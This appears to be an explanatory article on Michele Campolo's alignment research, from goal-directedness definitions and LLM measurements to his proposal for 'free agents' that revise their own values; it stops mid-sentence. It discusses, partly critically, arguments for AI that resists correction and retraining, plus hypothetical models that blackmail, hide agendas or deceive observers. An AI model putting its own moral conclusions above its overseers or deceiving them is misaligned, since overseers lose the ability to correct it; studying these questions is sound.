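# Michele Campolo on moral naturalism, free agents and AI that reasons about ethics

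## Campolo's work and the 2021 review of goal-directedness

Michele Campolo is an independent AI alignment researcher. Since 2021 he has argued on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum that AI should reach its own moral conclusions instead of following values its designers set. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics, took part in AI Safety Camp in 2020 and did research for four years at CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research in Blackpool, formerly the EA Hotel. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, he describes the camp's project on goals in AI and then his own project, which draws on moral philosophy and looks for AI aligned with the interests of all sentient life as well as with human values.

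The question behind this work, as Campolo describes it in his EA Forum profile, is how someone with AI technology in the year 1500 could build a system that tells them witch hunts are a terrible idea and convincingly explains why, even though many people around them think the opposite. In another version of the profile, he adds that he is trying to solve the same problem for the twenty-first century. He also says he wants to avoid producing AI that people can use for bad purposes.

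### Terms

Many researchers use "alignment" more narrowly than Campolo does. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the field as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. In this sense, a household robot that clears the table when asked, breaks no glasses and stops on command is aligned, and so is a machine that faithfully helps a witch-hunter.

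Ethics covers questions such as whether a particular lie was wrong, while metaethics covers what kind of claim "that lie was wrong" is, whether any such claim is true, and how anyone could know. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. They might say, for example, that slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Some are error theorists, who think "witch hunts are wrong" is a sincere attempt to state a fact where there is none, much as most people now think of "she put a spell on the cow". Epistemic naturalism is the view that people can learn about right and wrong by observing the natural world, so someone might discover that cruelty is wrong roughly as someone once discovered that arsenic is poisonous.

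Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, negative for a burn and positive for a warm bath. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a machine could be far cleverer than any person and have making paper clips as its only final goal. Campolo's later claim that enough knowledge leads a conscious agent to act morally is in tension with that thesis.

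### Five tests for a goal

Campolo's first research in the field was on goal-directedness rather than ethics. Goal-directedness is roughly how well a system's behavior can be described as pursuing a goal. Campolo studied it in an AI Safety Camp team with Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Sabrina Tang. Shimi (2020) collected the team's early posts in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*. The posts gave their individual authors' ideas rather than an agreed view.

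Campolo's post in that collection treated a short description of an agent's behaviour as a sign that the agent has a goal. A chess program that looks up its reply to every position in a giant table needs a larger table for a larger board. A program that searches for winning moves needs no extra code, because "win" describes its play on a board of any size. Campolo warned that if a short statement of the goal generates everything an agent does, a mistake in that statement can produce behaviour arbitrarily far from what the designer wanted. One commenter objected that an agent that always takes action A follows a very short rule but pursues no goal. Campolo agreed, since such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still take action A when conditions become unfavourable.

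Shimi, Campolo and Collman then wrote the "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness", posted on the Alignment Forum in January 2021. They wanted to examine a claim common among alignment researchers, that strongly goal-directed systems are more dangerous than others. Stephen Omohundro had argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to improve itself, because a better system is more likely to reach the goal. If goal-directedness is the source of danger, a less goal-directed design might be safer, but nobody could judge such a design without knowing what "less goal-directed" meant. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Shimi (2020) also gave a practical reason to clarify the concept, which is that it would help people who monitor a model during training check it for goal-directedness.

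The three authors collected intuitions about goal-directedness from alignment research, philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and turned each into a test for proposed definitions. They did not commit to holding these intuitions themselves.

The first concerns what may count as a goal. Decision theorists would say a utility function, which gives each state or history of the world a number for how desirable it is. Rohin Shah, whose posts had started much of the discussion, showed that this definition is too broad. Whatever a system does, even if it only twitches, some utility function assigns 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other, so the system maximises that function perfectly. A definition therefore has to restrict the permitted functions, perhaps to simple ones, or build goals out of something else. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had suggested building them out of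 the concepts that the system itself uses.

The review next considers explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system, based on its physics, its design, or the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. He called the last the intentional stance and thought it justified where it improves prediction. For example, ascribing desires to a football player helps a great deal in predicting what the player will do, but is unnecessary for predicting the flight of the ball. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had applied a similar idea to simulated trajectories, comparing a mechanical explanation of each with a goal-based one. Their method classified running in circles as mechanical and heading straight for a particular zone as goal-driven. The review's test is that the more goal-directed a system is, the better goals should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical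 explanation. Commenting on a draft, Shah called this a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but doubted that we could learn much about AI risk from it.

The literature almost unanimously linked goal-directedness to generalisation. Psychologists have long contrasted habits, which are quick and inflexible, with goal-directed behaviour, which takes more effort but adapts when circumstances change. Campolo and his co-authors found no rebuttal to the idea that a goal-directed system adapts, at least if it is competent. There was less agreement about far-sightedness. Nearly all alignment researchers thought that goal-directed systems weigh long-term consequences, while Dennett and the neuroscientists gave the point no special place. The reviewers suspected that the alignment researchers had started from their worries about systems that deceive their trainers now in order to act freely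 later, which requires weighing long-term consequences.

On the last intuition, about competence, the review distinguished "ideal accomplishment", which is how far a system can get towards its goal, from efficiency, which is how fast it gets there. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does, so beyond some minimum, ideal accomplishment should not affect how goal-directed a system is. Efficiency should rise with goal-directedness. Jessica Taylor's proposed "quantilizers" complicated this, because they choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. They might still reach the goal while giving up some efficiency. The review did not address which goals a capable system will have, which is the subject of Bostrom's thesis.

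A thermostat and a chess program that searches ahead show how the tests work. Both pass the first test because each has a simple goal, a room at 20 degrees or a won game. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior well, but "the switch closes when the sensor is cold" is just as short and predicts the same things. A mechanical explanation of the chess program would mean following an enormous calculation, whereas "it is trying to win" gives a fair idea of the result with almost no calculation. If someone holds a match under the thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off while the room freezes. In a position it has never met, the chess program still looks for a win. The thermostat responds only to the present temperature, while the chess program may give up a queen for an advantage ten moves later, though it considers nothing beyond the board. A weak heater does not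 make the thermostat less goal-directed, and losing to a stronger opponent does not make the chess program less goal-directed. By these tests the chess program is much more goal-directed than the thermostat, but the thermostat is still goal-directed to some degree, which fits the review's assumption that goal-directedness has levels.

### Optimisation, agency and four definitions

Optimisation is a related concept, and in one sense it means searching through possibilities for the best one. Those who define goal-directedness by a system's internal structure usually require such a search. Dennett does not, and he counts a thermostat as goal-directed even though it doesn't search. Campolo and his co-authors concluded that neither goal-directedness nor optimisation could include the other unless one rejected half the literature. Alex Flint used a broader sense, in which an optimising system reliably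 pushes its surroundings towards a small set of target states. A growing tree does that but hardly passes the five tests, while an incompetent system may have a goal without moving its surroundings towards any target.

Agency overlaps with goal-directedness too, and Ngo used the two terms interchangeably. But Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, working across several sciences, required an agent to distinguish itself from its environment, actively act on that environment and follow its own norms. They excluded systems that only satisfy a function imposed from outside, which would rule out much of what AI researchers call agents. The review kept goal-directedness as the more tractable idea.

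They then applied the tests to four proposals. Dennett's intentional stance did well on explanation and generalisation but left "better explained" vague, which matters because people see minds so readily. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that picked out keywords and turned statements into questions, quickly grew attached to it. A second proposal made Dennett's more precise by calling a system goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as maximising some utility function. This deals with Shah's twitch, since a function that records every movement is no simpler than the mechanism, though how to measure simplicity remained open. Ngo's proposal listed six traits, including planning, coherence and self-awareness. It satisfied most of the tests, but they thought it was better at explaining how goal-directedness emerges than at predicting what a goal-directed system will do.

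The fourth, by Vanessa Kosoy, was fully mathematical. Let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. It has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ (a starting set of probabilities about the world) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and D measures how far ζ is from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple worlds. Matching the agent at its own goal therefore takes a program at least g bits longer than the description of the goal. Of two policies with the same goal, the one with the higher g achieves more expected utility, so the definition passes the efficiency test. It doesn't account for far-sightedness, and it doesn't guarantee that a policy with a high finite g is easy to explain. The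 review still rates it as one of the two most promising definitions, along with the tightened version of Dennett's.

### Objections

The sharpest comments were about method. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, rather than one drawn from what people seem to be saying. If none exists, he wrote, "great! Those arguments are wrong then." Shimi replied that proving that no such property exists looks extremely hard. He thought it would probably be better to make the common cluster of ideas precise and then see whether the arguments hold. Kokotajlo answered that even if they failed on that definition, he would not be satisfied until somebody had tried hard to make them work. Kokotajlo seems to have the stronger argument as far as risk is concerned, and Shimi partly conceded, agreeing that a definition that dropped some of the intuitions but served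 the risk arguments would be "totally fine".

Ngo objected to the emphasis on behaviour. He wrote that there were no human-level general AI systems to observe, so researchers had to ask how training might produce goals. He added that a deceptive system could behave well while being observed, and that the developers of a dangerous system would need to know why it had become dangerous. Shimi agreed that training was important but wanted to define goal-directedness first, in a form that researchers could check by looking inside a model.

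### Later measurements

Since then, researchers have moved from listing intuitions about goal-directedness to measuring it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness and gave algorithms for computing it, either for a known utility function or for a class of candidate utility functions.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, cite the 2021 review among work that fails to separate goal-directedness from capability. The criticism is only half fair, since the review did set ideal accomplishment aside, but its efficiency test still rewards plain skill. Their own definition is a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for the goal it has been given. The score is

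GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If random choices give a tower of 15 cm and the model builds one of 16.5 cm when its abilities would have allowed 17 cm, it scores 0.75. A less capable model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

To estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated the combined result. The tasks used three to five virtual blocks. The model could measure their heights any number of times, with a typical error of about a tenth of the height. In one task it had to build the tallest tower of two blocks. In others it had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, sometimes with random interference and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added.

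Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. The length of the text the models had to handle did not explain the drop. GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly in isolation but lost that advantage in the larger task, so a model can have a skill without fully using it toward a goal. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

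The models date from spring 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old, so the method matters more than the ranking. It covers one simple environment and only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so models that seem to make little effort with the blocks could be pursuing those aims instead.

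*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally that no such measure is objective, because any score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system. Dennett could have accepted that, and systems can still be compared under a single model of goals. Ngo's worry about deception is more serious. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to it, arguing that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since appearing helpful may be useful to a system with the wrong goals.

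## The case for AI that forms its own moral views, and how a free agent would work

By 2022 Campolo had moved from asking what a goal is to whose goals an AI should have. He wrote *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment* for an EA Forum criticism contest, and returned to the subject in two short posts in August 2025.

### The argument from misuse

Most alignment research, as Campolo describes it, starts from the worry that AIs will become very good at achieving goals that differ from their designers' goals. Researchers therefore try to keep AI under control and to give it the right goals, either by specifying them precisely or by having it learn them from watching people. Campolo accepted all of this reasoning but added that the same methods make AI a better tool for whoever controls it, including a would-be dictator. Alignment research would then improve the futures in which AI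 escapes control and worsen those in which a bad person controls it. Which effect is larger depends on how likely each kind of future is, and on whether extinction is worse than a lasting dystopia. In a reply on LessWrong, Campolo said he thought futures shaped by uncontrolled AI were unlikely.

His alternative is an AI that forms its own values while learning about the world, and questions them as people question theirs. In *Ongoing project on moral AI*, the introduction to his series of posts, he says aiming for "moral" AI is better than aiming for "safe" or "aligned" AI.

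One EA Forum commenter pointed out that developers align a model with their own aims rather than every user's, and that current models already refuse many requests. A malevolent group, the commenter argued, would build its own system and not train it to reason about morality. Campolo replied that he had claimed only that research on moral reasoning is less likely to help bad actors than research on control. Stopping them would require either ending AI research altogether or keeping powerful, controllable AI out of their hands, and he did not think moral reasoning in AI could do the second. The commenter concluded that the idea was more valuable for reaching the best outcomes than for avoiding the worst. That seems right, because by Campolo's own account nearly all AI research goes into machines that do what their owners want, so a dictator will have access to many of them even if other AI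 systems reason about morality.

### Moral error and the ranking of causes

The better argument for Campolo's project is that the people instructing an AI may be wrong about what is good. In *Doing good... best?* he points out that the Christians who started the Crusades probably believed they were doing good, and that a worldwide survey in 1500 might have approved of torture. An AI that followed such a survey would have perpetuated the mistake.

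Evolutionary debunking arguments give a more general reason to distrust inherited values. They hold that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, count these among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing our values, and argue that they raise difficulties even for stating the alignment problem. An essay from the research organisation Forethought goes further than Campolo. Its author wants humanity to hand over to AIs that "deeply and carefully philosophize" and then do what they find best, even where that is far from current practice. Campolo's proposal doesn't require such a handover. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Campolo wrote that an independent thinker could do what it thinks best "only by communicating via a chat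 interface". Most people might ignore it at first, and change would be slow and partly under human control.

He also thinks such a machine could help people decide which problems to work on. Experts and forecasters disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and so about how much to spend on alignment instead of, say, medical research. Campolo suggests pairing an AI that is very good at ethics with one that is very good at planning. He answers the objection that this requires solving alignment first by imagining a language model that does independent moral reasoning 60% of the time, blackmails the user 10% of the time, leaks personal data 10%, hallucinates 10%, and in the remaining 10% seems to be reasoning about morality while pursuing a secret agenda. He says that a group of philosophers could still learn from this model, and that its faults are not specific to moral reasoning.

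The philosophers could easily discard the blackmail. But answers written to serve the secret agenda look the same as genuine reasoning, so about one in seven of the answers that look like moral reasoning (10 out of 70) would be an attempt to steer them. They could check each argument on its merits, as Campolo expects them to. But he also hopes the machine will become better at philosophy than its readers, which would weaken that protection.

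### The case for human control

Those who want AI to stay under human control can accept that people make moral mistakes. They argue that a machine can make them too, and that someone must be able to stop and correct it. A developer who finds that a model has reasoned its way to a terrible conclusion needs to be able to change the model, whether or not it agrees.

Campolo's design would make an AI harder to correct. He expects free agents to resist misuse because many mutually supporting beliefs would motivate their actions. To change such an agent, someone might have to retrain it from scratch. He concedes that this could be a disadvantage for engineers, but accepts it in exchange for the resistance to misuse. However, an agent's makers may not know in advance whether they have built a good one, and if it turns out to be bad, the same resistance that would stop a thief from corrupting it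 would also stop them from repairing it.

An AI with good morals may still be unsafe. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that the connection between moral alignment and safe behaviour is weaker than many have hoped, even for an AI that follows deontological rules, which forbid certain kinds of act such as harming people. *Safe AI and moral AI*, a post on the EA Forum, counts an AI as safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and treats this as conceptually independent of whether the AI is moral. Its broad notion of a moral AI includes one that has devised its own principles, perhaps ones that no human can follow. Suppose an AI became sincerely convinced that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs every human interest. It might wreck the food supply, even if some philosophers found its reasoning respectable.

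Campolo's partial answer is that independent thinking does not require freedom of action. A free agent could be as restricted as a chatbot that can only answer yes or no. Much of the worry about autonomy concerns machines that act. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which has no time to consult anyone before it swerves, and argues that such autonomy reduces human control or oversight. A chatbot that only offers moral opinions avoids that problem, but it would be of little use unless people acted on them. Campolo also suggests connecting it to a planner to rank causes, which would bring it closer to acting.

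In 2022 he also replied to the objection that his approach might create new bad actors. He guessed that these AIs would be about as dangerous as bad humans, since they would start without power and would have to compete with other independent thinkers. He said he was not talking about superintelligent AI, so his reply does little to address the risk from systems much more capable than people.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a position between these two. According to *Constitutional AI Alignment*, the latest version explains many of its decisions as well as setting out what the AI should do. The post's author thinks these explanations should help a very capable model behave well in situations nobody foresaw, and keep its behaviour more stable when it reflects on its values. Campolo agrees with the philosopher Mark Hunyadi that a machine programmed with ethical principles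 only executes them, and he could say the same of a machine that is also given reasons for the principles. But a model that can follow those reasons can also find faults in them. It differs from a free agent mainly in that its developer wrote the first draft of its values in detail and decides which revisions to accept.

### From the 2021 sketch to free agents

In *Naturalism and AI alignment* (April 2021), Campolo proposed an agent that derives its own preferences from its knowledge of the natural world. He took the idea further in *From language to ethics by automated reasoning* (November 2021), where he listed factors that might explain why some people behave ethically: first-person experience, empathy and the ability to understand other minds, social and cultural drives, and moral reasoning. Nobody knew how to build an AI with all of them, but he thought some might be unnecessary if morality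 depends on objective features of the world. He conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world, expressed in natural language, could become aligned just by reasoning, without empathy, social drives or conscious experience.

The AI would consider whether anything in the world is valuable and act on its conclusion. If it concluded that consciousness has some value and that reducing suffering is better than maximising it, the conjecture would probably be correct. Agreement among differently built AIs would make this more likely. The most likely failure would be the AI concluding that nothing matters. Campolo said that if many variants reached that conclusion, people should accept that morality is subjective and specific to creatures like us.

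Campolo thought moral uncertainty might lead even an AI that leaned towards nihilism to act on moral considerations. Suppose it is 90% sure that nothing matters and thinks there is a 10% chance that suffering does. If nothing matters, it has no reason to prefer either of two actions, so it may choose between them based on the 10% chance that suffering matters. He cautioned that the result would depend on how the AI combined its different views.

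*Free agents*, which Campolo posted in December 2023, replaces the sketch with a toy model. The first part of the model is standard in AI research. The agent explores its surroundings and maps them as a graph G = (V, E), where each point in V is a state of the world and each arrow in E is an action that leads from one state to another. The agent adds points and arrows as it learns.

The agent also has an evaluation, a function f that assigns a number to every state on the map. The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers, while still exploring. The designer chooses the first version of f. Campolo says that in humans and other animals, evolution supplied it, and that we perceive it as valence.

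Besides ordinary actions, the agent has mental actions, which change a private workspace instead of the world. Each state comes with a string of bits, the raw data the agent can get from it. One mental action might copy part of that string into the workspace, and others might reset some bits to zero, add 1, or compare the result with something in memory. Given enough memory and time, the agent could combine these steps to compute anything computable. At first it doesn't know what its mental actions do. It learns to use them because they help it get things done, much as a person learns to picture a sofa in another corner before moving it. If the world were so simple that thinking gave no advantage, the agent would never learn to reason and would keep pursuing whatever its designer had specified.

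Campolo contrasts a free agent with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts with a probability for every possible environment and updates those probabilities by a fixed rule. AIXI doesn't need learnt reasoning, and it never re-evaluates the reward it maximises. A free agent applies the reasoning it has learnt to its own evaluation as well. From time to time it stops acting in the world, thinks, and revises f based on its previous values and what it now knows.

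Here is an invented illustration. A designer builds an agent to run a hen farm and sets the values by the number of eggs:

| State of the farm | Value before reasoning | Value after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hens in cages, many eggs | 5 | 1 |
| Hens loose, fewer eggs | 2 | 2 |

At first the agent cages the hens. Later it copies what it knows about the cages into its workspace and compares this with what it has learnt about injured animals. It finds the same signs of distress and concludes that it has been ignoring something bad. It lowers the first value to 1 and lets the hens out from then on. Its map still has the same two states and the same actions leading to them. An ordinary planner that found that caged hens fall ill and lay less might also open the cages, but its aim would be to get more eggs.

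### Why a belief about value would change anything

The illustration skips a step, because nothing in the toy model causes the numbers in f to change when the agent reaches a conclusion about what is good. The agent could notice that the hens are suffering, store the fact and go on caging them.

Campolo offers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the agent will form beliefs about value, defined as beliefs that make it update its evaluation to match. He admits that this assumes what the objector says is missing. The second is to point out that some facts, such as the existence of extreme suffering, seem to motivate at least some complex agents by themselves.

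The other is to build the connection in, which he illustrates with a robot. Its programmers have given it rules for acting, such as ducking when something flies at its head. For fun, they have also given it a rule for forming beliefs: if it ever sees yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour and that it should choose the yellower of two otherwise identical things. At first this belief is a useless sentence in memory. But the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When the mechanism finds a conflict, it saves an action that fits the belief better. The next time the same situation arises, it makes the robot take that action and then overwrites the old rule. After many choices that conflicted with its belief, the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones.

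Campolo gets a free agent by replacing the rule about yellow with reasoning that the agent has learnt for itself. He also defines a belief about value as one accompanied by the belief that acting in line with it is more reasonable than acting against it. The agent then has no motive to remove the mechanism unless it clashes badly with the agent's initial evaluation. Campolo grants that an agent with a built-in mechanism may not be completely free, but says his aim is an agent that behaves ethically.

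The robot example shows that a belief about value can come to control an agent's behaviour without anything mysterious. But the mechanism works just as well for a belief about the value of yellow as for one about suffering, so whether the agent turns out good depends entirely on the reasoning that produces its beliefs.

Campolo added another example after readers commented on a draft. Training adjusts a language model to minimise a loss function L, which measures how far its outputs are from what its developers want. In the example, someone shows the model the formula for L, asks which loss function would have made its outputs more moral, and trains a new model with the loss function it proposes. Campolo told a sceptical commenter that the person and the model, treated as a single agent, have used the agent's learnt reasoning to change its own objective, and could do so repeatedly. He admitted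 that the models of 2023 could not answer this question, but thought they might already be able to suggest useful changes to their training.

The commenter had asked how a free agent differs from any other machine that maximises a utility function, when the designer must still find a process that leads to safe values. Campolo conceded that one fixed function could in theory describe the whole process, but said the laws of physics could too, and he thought it might be more useful to describe the agent as changing functions. His reply resembles Shah's example of the twitching system, which also maximises some function. It doesn't solve the practical problem the commenter raised, because the designer now has to choose a good way of revising values instead of good values.

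### How far free agents would agree

A reader of *Free agents* thought there was a high chance that agents with different starting instincts would reach moral views we would reject. Campolo disagreed because he doubted that morality depends so heavily on what evolution gave us. Some people now worry about the suffering of wild animals, including snakes and insects, which many of us instinctively find repulsive. He thought that people who lost their empathy would find it harder to care about these animals but would not stop completely, because caring also relies on our ability to reason and generalise. He added that nobody had yet run the experiments that would show how likely the problem was, and that other alignment methods also have drawbacks.

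On the Alignment Forum, another commenter recalled stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others, in which the sociopaths came to understand ordinary values better and used that knowledge to manipulate people. He thinks human values are similar because humans start out alike, and an AI might not start out like us. This is a serious problem for the snake example, where reasoning extends a concern that people already have rather than creating concern in someone who has none.

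The same commenter took Campolo to believe that agents would revise their views toward roughly the same conclusions wherever they started. Campolo replied that he expected some convergence but didn't know how much, or from which starting points. The more convergence experiments showed, the less interested he would be in the initial evaluation. He suggested to another reader that some basic claims might hold in every culture, such as that reducing everyone's pain is better than maximising it, while others might depend on culture.

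Campolo gave two reasons for expecting values not to be arbitrary. First, he imagined a robot with a brain much like ours, able to feel pain and empathy, that had been through an ordinary school. He argued that nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants. But this robot starts out almost human, so the example fits the commenter's view as well as Campolo's. Second, he pointed to moral progress, citing the philosopher Michael Huemer on the spread of respect for individuals and opposition to needless coercion. The commenter replied that in a world of growing oppression, people would write articles celebrating the growth of loyalty. Campolo answered that few ethicists today cite the decline of patriotism as a reason to deny moral progress. This is weak evidence, since ethicists who grew up with the values that spread would probably approve of them.

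A more technical complaint was that Campolo says a free agent would become uncertain about its values, yet his graph and function do not represent uncertainty. One commenter wanted the agent to assign probabilities to many possible world models and moral views, and to act cautiously until the evidence improved. He also doubted that the agent could find evidence to settle questions that have divided philosophers for millennia, unless it was superhuman. Campolo said that real agents would be more complex than the toy model. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that the model describes well what a free agent looks like from the outside but "leaves many details underspecified".

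### From wantons to moral agents

In 2026 Campolo tried to describe some of the internal workings of a free agent. *From wantons to moral agents* seems to be a new post, not a retitled version of *From nothing to important actions: agents that act morally*, which he published on 27 April 2026. He wrote most of *From wantons to moral agents* at a seminar called AFFINE, which apparently began after that date.

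In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. His examples are animals and very young children. A person, by contrast, can crave a cigarette and also want not to act on the craving.

Campolo describes a wanton as the sum of several forces, such as reflexes, habits and emotions, each of which pushes for each available action with some strength. The wanton takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces comes from what seems worth doing to the wanton after it has reasoned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hungry animal in a maze comes across water. Hunger pushes for searching on with strength 6, and thirst pushes for drinking with strength 1. Reasoning that there may be no water further on adds 7 for drinking, so the animal drinks, by 8 to 6. It would have drunk even without thirst,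 but without reasoning it would have kept searching, so in Campolo's terms reasoning is the main cause of what it did.

An animal that plans well has learnt to estimate how far it is from finishing a task and to notice when it is unsure. Campolo argues that if its reasoning becomes general enough, it will eventually apply these habits to itself. It will see that different forces drive its behaviour, including its own judgement of what is worth doing, and it will ask whether that judgement could be wrong. He expects it to conclude that following a reliable way of working out what is worth doing is better than following an unreliable one or giving in to the strongest impulse. The animal is then no longer a wanton, because it prefers to be moved by one force over the others.

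This fills part of the gap in the 2023 model, where the agent acted on its conclusions because someone had built it to. The new agent comes to endorse acting on them. Campolo does not explain why its conclusions would be good, but assumes for the purposes of the post that agents which know enough and reason long enough will agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. An agent that reached a different aim by reasoning could endorse its own judgement just as firmly.

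He replies that the account needs to be only approximately correct to help people build moral agents. If an agent stopped focusing on the important questions, its designers could steer it back, and the human biases in its training data would make it more likely to favour less suffering over more. Both would probably help, but the agent's conclusions would then depend more on the people who made it. Campolo has not yet formalised this kind of reasoning. He would like to turn the account into a theorem, but expects it would be very hard to check whether a real AI system satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

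## Whether knowledge alone can make an agent act morally

Campolo's free agents change what they pursue by reasoning about it. Philosophers have long disputed whether reasoning can do this on its own. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On this view, learning that a stranger is in pain leads people to help only if they already have a relevant desire, such as wanting others not to suffer. Campolo thinks any conscious agent that knew enough would come to care about suffering, no matter whose it was.

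### Judgements that move people

In *On value in humans, other animals, and AI* (January 2023), Campolo distinguishes drives such as hunger and thirst, which stay much the same throughout life, from drives based on what people consider worth doing, which change as they think and gain experience. For example, a believer who comes to find the idea of God inconsistent with everything else he knows stops praying. Even a shopping list works this way, since someone decides what seems worth buying and then buys it. Campolo thought that AI systems lacked this link between reflection and action because their designers or users still chose their tasks.

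A Humean can accept all of this, because the shopper wants dinner and reasoning only shows how to get it. When a reader on the Alignment Forum pressed Campolo on how ethics comes in, he gave a four-step argument. Some state of mind feels bad to whoever has it, so it is bad for many minds to be in that state. Causing it on a large scale is therefore bad, so he will avoid actions that cause it. He said that if someone changed the second step to "it is good for many minds to be in that state", most reflective people would find it less logical.

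The reader replied that the chain seems logical only because of the word "bad", which children learn from punishment and from things they want to avoid. Without that word, the chain goes from "everyone wants to avoid their own suffering" to "everyone should avoid causing suffering". Campolo answered that many adults no longer use "bad" for whatever their parents forbid. But he did not explain why a state that is bad for one person gives anyone else a reason to prevent it.

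### The curse

*Agents that act for reasons: a thought experiment* (January 2024) examines what would still move someone who had no feelings. In it, you are under an unknown curse and can no longer have any positive or negative feeling. Injuries don't hurt, nothing makes you anxious, excited or sad, and you are never curious or amused. You also can't die or fall permanently unconscious, and if someone stabs you, your body recovers fully. Other people still feel things as usual. You can't find out what caused the curse or how to reverse it. You still understand the world, so "this person is feeling good right now" makes sense to you, though you can't recall or imagine what feeling good is like. What do you do?

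Campolo takes four kinds of motivation from the philosopher Michael Huemer: appetites, emotions, prudence (concern for one's own interests) and impartial reasons, such as seeing that something is good or fair. The curse removes appetites and emotions, and Campolo doubts that self-interest would still make sense without them. He guesses that at least some people would do things for others, because nothing else would seem worth doing. He also claims that someone could build an AI in roughly the same state of mind, and it would act morally for the same reason.

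The cursed person might instead sit down and do nothing. Even if some people did help, Humeans usually think of a desire as a tendency to bring something about, which need not involve any feeling. A cursed mother who goes on looking after her child still has such a desire. She also cared about the child for years before the curse, while a new AI might never have cared about anyone. So the story makes it plausible that concern for others can outlast feeling, but not that knowledge can create that concern.

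### From reward to concern for others

Campolo's most ambitious argument is in *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally* (August 2025). Stated in full, the claim is that for every conscious agent there is some body of knowledge that would lead it to act morally if it had it. He calls the argument speculative and gives working definitions of its terms:

| Term | Working definition | Example |
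|---|---|---|
| Conscious agent | Has experiences, here including good and bad feelings, and can roughly tell what it does from what happens to it | Someone who can feel the difference between raising an arm and having it raised |
| Knowledge | The result of experience and of reasoning about experience, with or without language | A caveman throws two stones at a wall and learns which is tougher |
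| Rational action | The agent sees patterns in how it acquires knowledge, roughly tells reliable ways from unreliable ones, and does X instead of Y when it has reliably learnt that X is better | He keeps the tougher stone |
| Moral action | The agent considers others' experiences, favours good ones over bad, is fairly impartial about whose they are, and does this because its own reasoning finds it important | A student takes an ethics course and becomes a lifeguard |

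The moral standard is low and mostly rules out things almost everyone would find very bad, such as killing many people for fun. But a robot that acts at random and happens to do no harm doesn't meet it, and neither does a four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to upset her parents.

The agent starts with reflexes, and good and bad feelings reinforce some of its actions. True beliefs usually help it get what feels good, so it learns to form beliefs reliably and to act on them. Later it examines its own experience and notices that extreme pain and pleasure hold its attention, stay in its memory and seem important. It will now act to prevent agony that it does not yet feel.

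Campolo uses a thought experiment to extend his argument from the agent's own pain to everyone else's. You know that you will soon suffer a great deal unless you press a button. You can think for as long as you like without fear, and you know you would not look back on the suffering as worthwhile. In a second version, the suffering will happen to someone else, who could be anyone. Whatever you decide, you will feel no guilt, empathy or sadistic pleasure, and no afterlife will reward or punish you. Campolo hopes you press the button both times. He thinks both decisions come from the same kind of reasoning, since nobody is suffering yet in either case. To him, extreme suffering seems important regardless of who experiences it.

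But people can press the button the first time to protect themselves and the second time because they have cared about others all their lives. Removing their empathy during the decision doesn't remove the values they have already formed through it. Someone who pressed only the first time could know all about the stranger's agony and have no facts wrong.

*From nothing to important actions: agents that act morally* (April 2026) offers a better argument, which starts from the fact that even a selfish agent has to plan for a future self somewhat distant from its present one. Campolo argues that acting for other people can't be completely alien to such an agent. This makes the step to morality easier to understand, but an agent can still decline to take it, since most people expect to become their future selves but not to become someone else.

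### Betting against nihilism

A rational agent might instead conclude that nothing matters. Campolo replies with a wager, which he had already suggested in 2021. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that nothing matters and gives a 1% chance to the view that suffering does. If suffering matters, pressing the stranger's button is worth 100 units. If nothing matters, it is worth 0. The expected values are:

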